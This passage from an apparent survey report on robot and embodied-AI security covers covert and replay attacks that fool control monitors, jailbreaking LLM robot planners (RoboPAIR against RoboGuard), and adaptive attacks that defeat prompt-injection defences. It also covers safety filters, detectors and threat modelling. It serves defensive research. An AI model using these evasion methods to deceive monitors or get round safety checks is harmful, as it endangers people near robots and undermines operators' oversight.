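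A lower tolerance would catch the slower attack but cause more false alarms. Drones and rovers need some tolerance because wind and friction push them off their planned paths, and sensor noise adds to the deviation (Bitdefender, *Researchers hack robotic vehicles to underscore safety risks to humans*).

In *Out of Control*, Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019) exploited this tolerance in monitors that compare a drone's or rover's behaviour with a model of its control system. According to Bitdefender, they developed an automated way to learn the thresholds of any vehicle that uses PID control, a common method that calculates each correction from the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. They then sized and timed the false deviations to stay within the thresholds.

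The monitors failed to detect the attacks, whose effects included vehicle crashes and large deviations from the target. An extended version, *Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques* (2020), describes three kinds of attack that evade such monitors. Unlike Smith's attack, these depend on the detector's settings. A tighter threshold would limit how fast the error can grow, but it would also cause more alarms on windy days.

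### Replayed data at a factory and on robot arms

The best-known industrial precedent is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that destroyed uranium-enrichment centrifuges in Iran. *Deception-Resistant Stochastic Manufacturing for Automated Production Lines* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes how it got in through an engineer's computer and USB sticks, then changed the centrifuges' speed while replaying recorded normal data to the operators' monitoring system. Unlike Smith's attacker, the malware did not have to calculate and subtract its own effects, because this was a replay attack.

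A similar attack works on robot arms. *CORMAND2* (Pu, He and colleagues, 2024) tested one on seven industrial robots: two from ABB and one each from KUKA, Universal Robots, COMAU, NACHI and UFACTORY. The attacker needs access to the factory network and the robot's program. The attacker's software reads the robot's reported joint angles until it has recognised a complete work cycle, then replays that cycle to the monitoring system while the robot runs an altered program.

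On the ABB arms, Pu and colleagues used the attack to slow production, block a camera with a product and misplace a part, which ruined the assembled product. A published type of anomaly detector that checked the reported joint angles and speeds flagged 2.4% of samples during the attack and 2.7% during normal work, so its alarms could not show whether an attack was under way. On the other five robots, the rates averaged 0.40% and 0.45%. The attack also delayed each altered message by only 1.7 milliseconds on average, which makes it hard to detect from network traffic.

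In both cases, the attacker deceived the people and programs watching the machine. Smith's attack also deceives the controller. The robot arms, by contrast, could follow their altered programs accurately, using genuine joint readings, while the operators' screens showed something else.

The arms were repeating a fixed task, which CORMAND2 depends on because it needs at least three cycles to recognise the pattern. A warehouse robot that takes a different route every time gives an attacker no such pattern to record. To hide a change in its route, the attacker would have to calculate what the sensors should be reporting.

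### Measuring something the attacker cannot reach

A sensor outside the attacker's control can expose the false data if the attack changes what that sensor measures. Pu and colleagues used a separate power meter. They trained a small neural network to predict the robot arm's power use from its reported joint movements, then compared the prediction with the meter's reading. The detector can run on equipment that has no connection to the factory network.

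The detector identified CORMAND2 at an average rate of 96.5%, with a delay of 0.1 seconds. It also detected speed changes as small as 5 millimetres per second, at an average rate above 93%. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that such detectors can raise false alarms.

Power consumption is only indirect evidence of where an arm is. Two movements at the same speed to slightly different places may use almost the same power, and a slow drift may not be noticeable in the power readings. An arm that drifted at 4 millimetres per second, just below the speed change in the test, would be 5 centimetres off after 12.5 seconds. A camera that measures the arm's position could detect the drift more easily, if the attacker cannot alter its images.

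Sensors that the attacker has not altered do not always reveal the damage. *A Dynamic Coding Scheme to Prevent Covert Cyber-Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) simulates a fighter aircraft's flight control system under an attacker who can alter one command channel and one sensor channel. The sensor readings stayed close to zero while the aircraft became unstable. The defender therefore has to work out which sensors would respond to each dangerous movement, not just count the protected ones.

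### Secret test signals

A defender can also have the warehouse robot's controller add a small random wiggle to its steering, then check whether the readings respond to it. A recording from yesterday contains yesterday's wiggle, so replaying it produces a residual.

Yang and colleagues applied this idea to two small but working production lines without making the robots wiggle. In every cycle, their system randomly changes how fast the robots and conveyor belts move and how long they wait, while keeping the total cycle time the same. It then uses the reported data to work out how long each step took. If t̂ᵢ is the expected duration of step i and tᵢ the duration found in the data, the residual for the cycle is

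Δ = Σᵢ |tᵢ − t̂ᵢ|

The system adds up how far Δ exceeds its normal average in each cycle and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

On a line with two ABB arms, the method detected an average of 99.7% of the cycles in a continuous replay attack, with false alarms in 0.01% of normal cycles. On a larger bottle-making line, the figures were 100% and 0.1%. When the attacker interfered in only five of every hundred cycles, detection stayed close to 100% for most tasks but fell to 86% for turning and milling.

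The method took 1 to 1.4 cycles on average to raise an alarm. A cycle lasts about 30 seconds on the first production line and more than five minutes on the second, so an alarm can limit how many faulty products leave the factory but would usually come too late to prevent a collision.

Test signals are much less useful against the covert attack, because the real robot carries out the test motion, the real sensors record it, and the attacker then subtracts only the displacement the attack added. Smith states that such probing signals cannot reveal the attacker. The production-line check has the same weakness. If an attacker shifted where an arm puts down a part and corrected the reported joint angles to match, the duration of each step could remain genuine.

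Yang and colleagues accept that an attacker who knows both the random commands and the machine's dynamics can defeat their method, but they consider such an attack impractical. They calculate that recording the data for every possible set of commands would take between 3 terabytes and 108 petabytes of storage, depending on the task. An attacker with a model of the machine could calculate the data instead, but Yang and colleagues argue that manufacturers keep the necessary details secret. However, Pu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the production-line study, point out that many manufacturers offer publicly accessible simulators of their robots. It is still unknown how accurate a model an attacker could build from one of these simulators.

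### Changing the system under the attacker

The covert attack depends on the attacker having a correct model of the system, so a defender can make that model wrong. Suppose the warehouse controller doubles every steering command before sending it, and the motor unit halves it before acting on it. An attacker who doesn't know this adds 0.1 centimetres to the transmitted command, which moves the robot by only 0.05 centimetres, and then subtracts 0.1 centimetres from the reading. That leaves a residual of 0.05 centimetres at every step.

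An attacker who watched the commands and the movements could soon work out a fixed factor of two. Practical versions use matrices that mix several signals, and some change over time. *Two-Way Coding in Control Systems Under Injection Attacks* (2019) describes earlier work that inserted such matrices into control systems to detect covert and zero-dynamics attacks. In the fighter-aircraft simulation, a coding scheme that changes over time made the previously invisible attack appear in the sensor readings, even though the attacker knew the encoder and decoder settings. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one simulated aircraft.

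Coding protects signals only between the encoder and the decoder. Smith notes that an attacker might also tamper with the physical sensors or connect another actuator in parallel, and CORMAND2 replaces the robot's own program. These attacks all interfere with the system outside the protected link.

### When the motion is not linear

The guarantee that the residual stays unchanged applies only to linear machines. Many machines behave almost linearly over short distances, but the effects of a robot's commands don't generally add together. If an attacker turns a car's steering by two extra degrees, the effect on its position depends on the car's speed and heading. An attacker who subtracted a correction calculated for a straight road would change the residual on a bend.

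*A Variational Autoencoder Framework* extends the attack to nonlinear systems. The attacker reads the original command, simulates how the machine would have responded to it, and replaces the real sensor readings with the simulated ones. A test signal in the command doesn't necessarily expose the attack, because the simulation can include that signal.

Replacing the readings, unlike Smith's subtraction, also removes genuine disturbances. If a worker bumps into the robot, the real reading jumps but the simulated one doesn't show it. A defender could test for this attack by giving the robot a small push and checking that its reported position changes, although the attacker might notice the jump in the real readings and copy it.

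Contact with an object is difficult to hide for the same reason. Suppose the warehouse robot drifts 5 centimetres to the side and runs into a shelf that stops it. An attacker who keeps subtracting another 0.1 centimetres per step is now correcting for movement that isn't happening, so the residual returns. To keep the readings normal, the attacker would have to know where the shelf is and how the robot behaves on impact. The attack can hide the drift towards the shelf much more easily than the collision, but an alarm triggered by the collision comes too late to prevent it.

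## Why do defences at one layer fail, and does stacking them help?

An alarm triggered by a collision comes too late to prevent it, so designers try to stop attacks earlier, at one of several points between the sensors and the motors. Each defence checks one kind of information and relies on other information, often from a layer it can't inspect, without checking it.

| Defence | What it checks | What it relies on |
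|---|---|---|
| Input filtering | Text, speech or images before the model receives them | A correct record of where each input came from |
| Model hardening | Nothing while the robot runs, because it changes the training | Clean training data, and attacks similar to those in training |
| Plan checking | The proposed steps, against safety rules | Complete rules and a correct list of nearby people and objects |
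| Safety filter | The next movement, against a physical limit | The state estimate and a correct model of the robot's motion |
| Anomaly detection | Whether readings agree with each other or with a prediction | At least one reading the attacker has not altered |

### Filtering inputs and hardening models

Covering all the text in the image stopped every printed-note attack in Samarakoon and colleagues' fruit-sorting tests, but it also hides legitimate labels. Liu and colleagues argue that a filter should check whether a source has the authority to change what the robot does, as well as whether a sentence is malicious, so each input should reach the planner with a record of its origin, authority, integrity and age. Every program along the way has to preserve that record, or a forgery can look trustworthy. In Dorzhiev's simulated robot, for example, false lidar distances reached the prompt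 as a harmless-looking sentence from the robot's own software.

Hardening means training a model to withstand attacks. In *Phantom Menace*, it almost eliminated the effect of blurred images on OpenVLA-OFT in simulation, although it made the older OpenVLA slightly worse at undisturbed tasks. Hardening adds little delay while the robot is running, which Liu and colleagues consider its main advantage. However, a robot maker that uses another company's model over the internet may be unable to retrain it. Hardening also protects only the model, so a hardened object detector doesn't help if an attacker replaces the message it sends to the planner.

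### Checking the plan with RoboGuard

A plan checker examines what the planner proposes, whatever caused the proposal. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe one called RoboGuard, which works in four steps:

1. The designer writes general safety rules. The tests used three: respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas.
2. As the robot explores, its mapping software builds a world model, a list of the regions and objects it has found and how they connect.
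3. A separate language model applies the rules to the world model and writes specific constraints, such as staying out of a region where a person is standing. It never receives the operator's request, so a jailbreak in the request can't influence it directly.
4. An ordinary program compares the proposed plan with these constraints, which are in temporal logic, a formal notation for what must always, never or eventually happen. If the plan breaks a constraint, the program replaces it with one that doesn't.

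PROTEA has a language model judge each step, whereas RoboGuard uses conventional software for the final comparison of the plan with the constraints. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's resulting plan always satisfies the constraints, but not that the constraints are the right ones. RoboGuard failed when its language model left out a constraint, sometimes because the danger was subtle, as in some tests where it had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. In one set of simulated settings, the attack success rate rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when the model wrote constraints without first reasoning step by step.

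The main tests used a GPT-4o planner and seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit and driving into a person. Each attack had 210 trials, covering ten wordings of each behaviour in three kinds of simulated setting. RoboPAIR, the automated jailbreaking method, produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. Attackers who ran RoboPAIR directly against the protected robot succeeded in 2.5% of trials with no inside information, and in 5.2% when they could see RoboGuard's internal state and the world model.

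On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR's success rate fell from 100% to zero in 35 trials, though the true rate could still be as high as about 8%. The robot also completed all ten safe tasks. Each check required one extra query to a language model and about 4,300 tokens (words or parts of words). The study does not report how many seconds the robot would have to wait for this.

RoboGuard depends on the robot's world model, as one of the real trials shows. The robot started with an empty world model and an instruction to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard allowed it to explore because the model contained nobody to protect. When the mapping software added a person, RoboGuard wrote a constraint and prevented the collision. It would not have written that constraint if a printed pattern had hidden the person from the object detector.

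Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly corrupted world model would cause safety failures. Their adaptive attackers could at most read the world model, not change it, so the 5.2% figure applies to attacks that enter only through the instruction.

### How a control barrier function works

A safety filter sits below the planner and checks each movement just before it reaches the motors. Many such filters use a control barrier function, which Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, define as follows. The designer chooses a function h(x) of the robot's state x that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. If the warehouse robot must stay at least 1.0 metre from a person, and d is the distance in metres, then

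h = d − 1.0

If the robot braked only when h reached zero, it would roll past the limit. The filter therefore restricts how fast h may fall, and the restriction tightens as the robot gets closer:

rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

Here α is a positive constant. (More generally, it can be any suitable increasing function of h.) When the robot drives straight towards a person who is standing still, d falls at the robot's speed v, so the condition becomes

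v ≤ α(d − 1.0)

Suppose α is 1 per second. At 4 metres the speed limit is 3 metres per second, so the robot can keep its usual speed of 1.5. At 2 metres the limit is 1 metre per second, at 1.2 metres it is 0.2, and at 1.0 metre it is zero. The robot therefore keeps slowing as it approaches the 1-metre distance and never gets closer than that.

In every control cycle, the filter receives the planner's command u₀ and looks for the closest command u that satisfies the condition:

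minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

f describes how the state changes by itself, g describes how commands change it, and ∇h describes how h depends on each part of the state. The filter leaves safe commands unchanged and alters unsafe ones as little as possible. If the condition always holds, a robot that starts in the safe region stays there, and one that something pushes out moves back towards it.

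This proof holds regardless of why the planner chose u₀, so the filter would stop the robot whether the dangerous command came from a jailbreak, a backdoor or a programming error. But the proof assumes that x is the robot's true state.

### A correct filter with a false distance

Suppose a forged message makes the robot overestimate its distance from the person by 0.6 metres. The estimate is then

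d̂ = d + 0.6

The filter stops the robot when the estimated distance d̂ reaches 1.0 metre, but the true distance is then only 0.4 metres. The filter's calculations are all correct, and the log records the stop as exactly at the limit.

The designer can correct for this if the error has a known upper bound e. The true distance is then never less than d̂ − e, so the filter can use that lower value:

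v ≤ α(d̂ − e − 1.0) ≤ α(d − 1.0)

The expression on the right is the original speed limit for the true distance, so the robot obeys that limit without knowing d. With e = 0.6, it stops when the estimate reaches 1.6 metres, at a true distance between 1.0 and 2.2 metres. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the same idea to more complicated machines by subtracting an error margin from h.

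The margin requires more free space. If a person beside a shelf leaves 2 metres of free aisle, a robot 60 centimetres wide can pass with 1.0 metre of clearance but not with 1.6. A robot required to keep 1.6 metres would wait until the person moved, even when its estimate was accurate.

Without a bound on the error, no margin is enough. If the true error is E, the robot stops at a distance of

1.0 + e − E

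With a margin of 0.6 metres, the robot can hit the person if the distance is overestimated by 1.6 metres. If the margin were larger, an attacker who can write any number into the message could write a larger number. For a sensor that reports distances of up to 10 metres, the margin would have to be 10 metres to cover every possible forgery. The robot would then need a reading of more than 11 metres to move forward, which the sensor can't give. The bound on the overestimate therefore has to come from outside the filter, such as from protected messages or a second sensor that the attacker can't reach.

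Researchers have built filters that tolerate moderate errors. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated one on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera. Nanayakkara and colleagues' version works even when the size of the error isn't known in advance. Small errors leave the original guarantee intact, but larger ones weaken it. For example, the guaranteed minimum distance between the robot and a person might fall from 1.0 metres to 0.7.

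GUARDIAN, by Rober, Rose and How (2026), is designed to defend against deliberate attacks on a vision model. In each cycle, it calculates every state the robot could be in if an attacker had changed each pixel by up to a fixed amount. It keeps the planned command if that command is safe for all those states. Otherwise, it chooses the command that is safest in the worst case.

Rober and colleagues tested GUARDIAN on a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. The aircraft left the runway without a filter that allowed for the attack, but stayed on it with GUARDIAN. GUARDIAN's calculation took 0.032 seconds, about a third of each control cycle. However, the camera images were only 8 by 16 pixels. The calculations done beforehand also grow exponentially with the number of quantities in the robot's state, so a humanoid with dozens of joints would need a different method.

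GUARDIAN's guarantee also depends on the assumed limit on pixel changes. A printed patch changes a few pixels by much more than a limit meant for faint changes across the whole image allows. A forged position message bypasses the vision model.

### When the distance is correct and the filter still fails

A correct state estimate isn't always enough either. Bao, Li and colleagues (*Not an Accident*, 2026) tested seven safety filters for humanoid robots and found ways to make each one fail using only ordinary requests. The robot could complete the original task and the attacker's added task separately, but the added task left its arms in a position or motion from which it could no longer complete the original task safely.

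These filters fail because they choose only the next movement, without checking whether it leads to a situation with no safe way out. In one case, the filter reacted to an obstacle, but the arm was moving too fast to turn away in time. Stronger corrections prevented this attack until they required more than the joints could deliver, at which point the filter found no solution.

Bao and colleagues reproduced one failure per filter on a Unitree G1 humanoid. These cases came from an experiment in which they searched for both the obstacle's position and the added task, and counted a robot as failing if it collided or got stuck. An attacker in a hospital would usually have to work with the furniture already there. The experiment therefore shows that the weakness exists, but not how often an attacker could use it.

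Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026) tested several of the same filters under random stress in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*. In simulation, a robot using the control barrier filter had no collisions when there were 5 obstacles, but it spent 35 time steps in collision when there were 15 and 106 when there were 30. Random errors in the measured distances changed that filter's results relatively little but made another filter's results much worse. The study has not been peer reviewed and covers one benchmark case with few repetitions. Random errors also go in both directions and partly cancel out, whereas an attacker can make every error an overestimate.

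### Looking for anomalies

An anomaly detector looks for signs of an attack in the data itself. A residual detector compares a sensor reading with a prediction. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) instead compares images from three cameras with overlapping views, and each camera's latest image with its previous one. An attack that distorts the images should make them inconsistent with each other.

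Sahu and colleagues first measured the damage such attacks do in a closed-loop driving simulator, using two driving models on one 1.13-kilometre route. Blur, electromagnetic interference and false objects lowered the driving score by up to 99%, even though the lidar and other sensors kept working. The score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

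The study reports that AD² detects these attacks more accurately than earlier detectors and with less computation. However, AD² learned from examples of the same three attacks, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence of how well it would detect others. Sahu and colleagues mention attackers who adapt to a detector but suggest that such attacks may not be feasible against a system running in real time.

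Pu and colleagues used a power meter to detect replayed robot data, and its 0.1-second delay is a better guide to detection speed.

Even rare false alarms add up when a detector checks many images. At 20 images a second, a car's detector checks 72,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 72 false alarms an hour. Requiring five suspicious images in a row would remove most of them but delay the alarm by a quarter of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 3.5 metres. An attacker could also avoid the alarm by disturbing only some of the images, and Sahu and colleagues found that intermittent attacks can cause severe failures.

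### Do several checks multiply the protection?

Since every defence misses something, the usual advice is to use several. Suppose an attack has to pass three checks, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss the same attack is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. But if all three use the same state estimate, an attacker who forges it may get past them together. In the worst case, they all miss the same 10% of attacks, and the second and third checks add nothing.

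Most real systems are somewhere between these extremes. Let q be the share of attacks that forge a shared input and so pass every check, and let r be each check's independent miss rate for the rest. Each check misses 10% overall, so

q + (1 − q)r = 0.1

and the chance that all three miss is

q + (1 − q)r³

| Attacks that forge the shared input | Attacks missed by all three checks |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
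| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% |

If one attack in a hundred forges the shared input, the combined miss rate is about 11 times what it would be if the checks were independent. Sensor fusion has the same problem when two sensors fail for the same reason. After the first few checks, removing the shared input helps more than adding another check that depends on it.

Stacked checks can also stop more attacks than they would if they failed independently. If each check covers what the others miss, no attack gets past all three. To achieve this, the designer has to know which attacks each check misses and choose others that catch them.

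The downsides of stacking are easier to predict. If three checks each wrongly stop 2% of harmless actions, together they stop between 2% and 6% of them, or 5.9% if their mistakes are independent. If the checks run one after another, their delays also add up.

The evidence from combined defences fits this arithmetic. In the fruit-sorting tests, a second call to GPT-4o stopped most of the attacks but not all, even though it used the same model and image as the first. In Dorzhiev's two-stage filter, by contrast, the messages that got through had to pass only one stage, because the second examined only what the first had flagged.

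RoboGuard adds a second layer of defence that takes different input from the planner. The planner's own safety training stopped few of RoboPAIR's attacks, but RoboGuard stopped nearly all of the rest, probably because its language model never receives the text that misled the planner. This is good evidence that stacking helps when the second layer does not depend on what the attacker has corrupted. Stacking would help less if the attacker could also corrupt the world model that RoboGuard relies on.

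### Why an adaptive attacker changes the rates

A 10% miss rate is an average over the attacks chosen for a test, so a particular attack's chance of passing may be higher or lower. If 100 of 1,000 test attacks pass a check, an attacker who finds one of those 100 may be able to use it every time, on every robot with the same software.

RoboGuard's tests show how much a failure rate can depend on the attack. The planner's safety training let through 1.3% of plain harmful requests, and RoboGuard let through about 2.5% of the unsafe plans that RoboPAIR produced. But an attacker would use RoboPAIR instead of a plain request, and 2.3% of RoboPAIR attacks got past both defences. That is about 70 times the rate of about 0.03% obtained by multiplying the two separate rates.

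An attacker who can test inputs may also defeat the checks one at a time. If three independent checks each let through one input in ten, finding an input that passes all three takes an average of 1,000 random attempts. But if the attacker can tell which check rejected an input, and can fix that problem without failing the checks already passed, each check takes about ten attempts and all three take about 30. Passing one real check may make another harder to pass, but a designer has to demonstrate this for the particular checks in use.

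The most extensive evidence about adaptive attackers comes from language models that aren't in robots. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations. They adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for successful attempts) and human testers. Most of the defences then let through more than 90% of attacks.

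Two of these defences used special prompts to help a model keep to the user's task. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human testers, including more than 500 in an online contest, succeeded in every scenario they were given. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites for a user, cites earlier work that tested eight prompt-injection defences and got past all of them.

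Neither result gives a success rate for robots. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and many attempts, while someone holding up a sign in front of a robot might get only one. But that person could prepare the attack on a copy of the robot, or on its model if that is public. Nasr and colleagues also tested each defence separately, so their study doesn't show how well a combination would work.

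Adaptive attacks have already beaten one robot defence. The umbrella attack on drones almost always got past PercepGuard once the researchers designed the pattern to do so. RoboGuard held up much better, with an attack success rate of 5.2%, but RoboPAIR made only 15 queries per attack. That is a much weaker test than those in *The Attacker Moves Second*, so the 5.2% should be treated as provisional.

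### The case for final physical limits

A robot doesn't need to recognise an attack to limit the harm. Feng and colleagues call the physical layer the last line of defence and recommend hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands. They also point to ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, which sets out how much force, pressure and energy a human body can tolerate.

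A speed limit shows the appeal of this approach. A moving robot's kinetic energy is ½mv², so a 100-kilogram robot has about 113 joules at 1.5 metres per second and 12.5 joules at 0.5. If the motor hardware enforces the lower speed near people, the robot has at most a ninth of the energy in a collision that it would have at the higher speed, whether the cause is a printed sign, a backdoor or an unknown attack.

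An independent stop works similarly. Suppose a separate distance scanner is wired directly to the robot's brakes, with no connection to its network or language model. If the three checks above all miss the same 10% of attacks, and the scanner independently misses 5% of those, the combined miss rate falls to 0.5%. If the fourth check instead used the forged state estimate, the rate might stay at 10%.

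This argument is strong for machines that can stop safely, such as a slow warehouse robot. It is weaker for a drone, which falls if its motors stop, and for a car in fast traffic. Attackers can also trigger the stop repeatedly until the robot is useless or its owner disconnects the scanner.

Physical limits also do not prevent harm that involves no dangerous movement. A robot can deliver the wrong medicine or park in front of an emergency exit without exceeding a speed or force limit. Preventing such harm requires checking the task as well as the movement.

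The stop also has to be independent in practice. A speed limit stored in software doesn't protect anyone if an attacker can change it over the network. For example, the official remote control didn't help when DARKNAVY took over a humanoid robot. A switch that physically cut power to the motors should still have worked, although the robot might have fallen over.

### Where researchers have concentrated

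Defence research has moved towards this last stage, just before or during movement. Liu and colleagues counted how many of 58 attack studies and 61 defence studies covered each part of an embodied AI system. One study can count towards several parts.

| Part of the system | Attack studies | Defence studies |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
| Action interfaces | 29 | 46 |
| Task planning | 17 | 22 |
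| Execution control | 5 | 18 |
| World state and position | 4 | 8 |
| Middleware, networks and outside services | 6 | 2 |
| Communication between robots | 4 | 4 |
| Memory and stored context | 2 | 2 |

Most of the defence studies (75%) cover action interfaces, where a model's output becomes a command. Only 3% cover middleware and networks, compared with 10% of the attack studies. A check on the next movement uses a state estimate that often arrives through middleware, so defences at the action interface can depend on a layer that few defence studies cover.

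World state has twice as many defence studies as attack studies, but Liu and colleagues explain that many of these defences protect the state only indirectly. Studies more often use the state estimate to make safety decisions than examine how an attacker could corrupt it.

These numbers measure researchers' attention, not how often attacks happen or how much harm they do. The survey concentrates on robots with large AI models, and only three of its 61 defence studies come from wider research on robot systems and networks. It therefore leaves out much conventional work on network security, so robot makers may have more tools for protecting middleware than the two studies suggest.

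## What must a threat model covering several layers specify?

A figure such as RoboGuard's 5.2% attack success rate means little without a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, access and knowledge, and what the defender can still rely on. A phrase such as "white-box, with pixel changes of at most 8 brightness levels" may be enough for a test of one vision model. A threat model for a complete robot needs eight entries: the physical outcome the attacker wants, access at each layer, knowledge, a joint budget, timing, feedback, persistence, and the parts that remain trusted.

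### What goes wrong when an entry is missing

The outcome should be a physical event that an observer could confirm, such as a robot hitting a pallet at more than 1 metre per second. If researchers don't specify the outcome, they may count any deviation as a success, as happened with the random-texture patch in *Off the Rails*.

A threat model must state, for every layer, what the attacker can read, alter or block. Gong and colleagues divide a robot into seven components and rate the attacker's access to the target in each study at one of four levels, from none to white-box. Rating access to all seven components this way would allow 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations, so calling a whole attack "gray-box" gives very little information. If access is left vague, readers may also miss an easier attack, such as sending speed commands instead of false lidar scans.

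A threat model should list the attacker's knowledge of the models and of the defences separately, since an attacker may have either without the other. Some studies assume knowledge that an outsider could hardly get. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers, describes an attack that distorts a car's lidar data through false satellite signals. To design the signals, the attacker needs the lidar image from the victim's car.

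Budget and timing matter more for combined attacks than for single ones. Two separate studies may each use weeks of computing to attack one layer. Combining their success rates assumes that an attacker has the computing time for both attacks and can make them work at the same moment. At 1.5 metres per second, the warehouse robot covers the last four metres to a pallet in 2.7 seconds, or about 27 control cycles, and a forged message must arrive within that time to have any effect.

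An attacker who gets feedback can adjust and try again, and one who learns which check rejected an input can defeat several checks one at a time. If a study doesn't report what feedback the attacker received, a reader may mistake the success rate after many attempts for the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

How long an attack can persist determines how long a test must run. Liu and colleagues point out that a one-off prompt injection often ends when the text disappears, but a robot with long-term memory may store the text and retrieve it as experience in later tasks. Automatic summaries can entrench it further. A test that stops after one task would miss these later effects.

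The last entry lists what the attacker can't corrupt. Liu and colleagues recommend that studies report the size of a defence's trusted computing base, which is all the parts that must work correctly for the defence to work. Without that list, two checks can appear independent even though both read the same state estimate.

### A graph of how errors spread

These entries describe the attacker, but they don't show whether the robot will pass an error on. Zhang and colleagues map this with a System Error Propagation Graph, which has three kinds of node: a physical attack, an error inside the system, and a physical consequence such as a collision. Each node has up to six attributes:

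- precision, or how closely the attacker controls the error
- continuity, or how reliably it lasts from frame to frame
- intensity, or how far it exceeds ordinary faults
- whether the victim vehicle is moving
- whether the error changes over time
- how far from the vehicle the error appears

An error can spread along a link between nodes only if the link's condition holds. Some links require several errors together. For example, a system that combines camera and lidar may miss an object only if both sensors miss it. An error keeps its attributes as it spreads unless a rule changes them. If the attack works in fewer than 90% of frames, the error's continuity is at most medium. A tracker can raise that to high because it keeps tracking objects through missed frames. Hard braking and collisions require an error close to the vehicle. If a later module would probably correct the error, the analyst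 removes the link or marks it "only if recovery fails".

One of their examples starts with laser pulses that make a lidar register a car that isn't there. The direct route is to place this ghost car just in front of the victim's car, which then brakes. But a nearby object should return a dense pattern of points, and that pattern is difficult to fake within 5 metres of a modern lidar. A longer route avoids this problem. The distances and speeds here are only illustrative.

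1. The attacker creates a ghost car 20 metres ahead in the next lane and maintains it from scan to scan. The victim is approaching it at 5 metres per second.
2. The tracker accepts the ghost as a vehicle and begins to record its motion.
3. The attacker shifts the ghost sideways at 0.8 metres per second. The prediction module extends this motion by four seconds and places the ghost 3.2 metres to the side, in the victim's lane, just as the victim arrives.
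4. The planner brakes hard for the predicted collision while the ghost is still far away.

A safeguard could break this path at two points. If the car accepts a vehicle only when its camera also finds one, the ghost never reaches the tracker. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the survey, researchers evaluated only four with sensor fusion. The other point is the prediction in step 3. According to Zhang and colleagues, Apollo uses its neural predictor only for close objects on roads without clear lane markings, and otherwise relies mainly on the lanes. On a marked road, it would probably predict that the ghost will stay in its lane, and that prediction would not cause the planner to brake.

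The link from prediction to braking therefore depends on the scenario. The same attack might work at an unmarked junction and fail on a main road, so the attacker has to find or create a suitable scene. Misread signs and processing delays also cause a crash only if the right traffic is there. Removing a nearby obstacle from the car's perception can cause a crash more directly.

Two experts built each graph separately and then settled their differences. Fifteen security researchers also reviewed the graphs, each checking one for a paper they had written or knew well. On every point, at least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct, but only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs represented uncertainty. A graph can rule out a path, but it can't give the probability that an attack succeeds, because ratings such as "medium" and "high" can't be multiplied. The survey also leaves out network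 attacks and robots controlled by foundation models (large general-purpose models such as LLMs), so an engineer would have to add nodes for a forged message or a notice on a shelf.

### Paths that earlier research overlooked

Zhang and colleagues used the graphs to find twelve attack paths that researchers had hardly studied, and they tested three of them on recorded driving data. In one test, they changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle". The tracker started a new track for the motorcycle and, after half a second, deleted the original track and its history. The new track was too short for the predictor to use, so the system had no forecast for a car it was still detecting. In another test, they delayed the lidar data by a second, and the detector that combined lidar and camera data missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. In the third, they shifted the self-driving car's estimate of its own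 position by less than a metre, and the predictor wrongly forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards it.

Most of the other paths combine entry points or steps. An attacker could spoof the camera and lidar together, or the satellite receiver and the motion sensors. A series of ghost objects and false predictions might keep a vehicle stopped at a junction indefinitely.

The three tests inserted errors into the data instead of attacking real sensors, and they used a simplified driving system built from three research models. According to the survey, such systems can behave differently from real vehicles. The results identify paths worth testing, but they don't show that an attacker could use those paths on the road.

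### From 286 combinations to one

Liu and colleagues give a wider list of entry points, with twelve attack surfaces for robots that use foundation models. The attacker might be a contractor who spends a week on the warehouse floor and knows the staff Wi-Fi password, but can't open the robot or change its software.

| Attack surface | Example in the warehouse | Can the contractor reach it first? |
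|---|---|---|
| Models, data and suppliers | Altered vision model | No |
| User instructions | Spoken order | Yes |
| Context and memory | False entry in the task history | No |
| Meaning of the surroundings | Notice on a shelf | Yes |
| Cameras and other sensors | Pattern on a pallet | Yes |
| World state and position | False entry in the state estimate | No |
| Internal reasoning | Altered calculation inside the model | No |
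| Task planning | Changed list of steps | No |
| Action interfaces | Changed call to a skill | No |
| Middleware, networks and outside services | Forged report from the ceiling camera | Yes |
| Communication between robots | False claim by a second robot | No, there is only one |
| Execution control | Changed motor command | No |

Twelve surfaces give 66 pairs and 220 triples. With four reachable surfaces, only six pairs and four triples remain.

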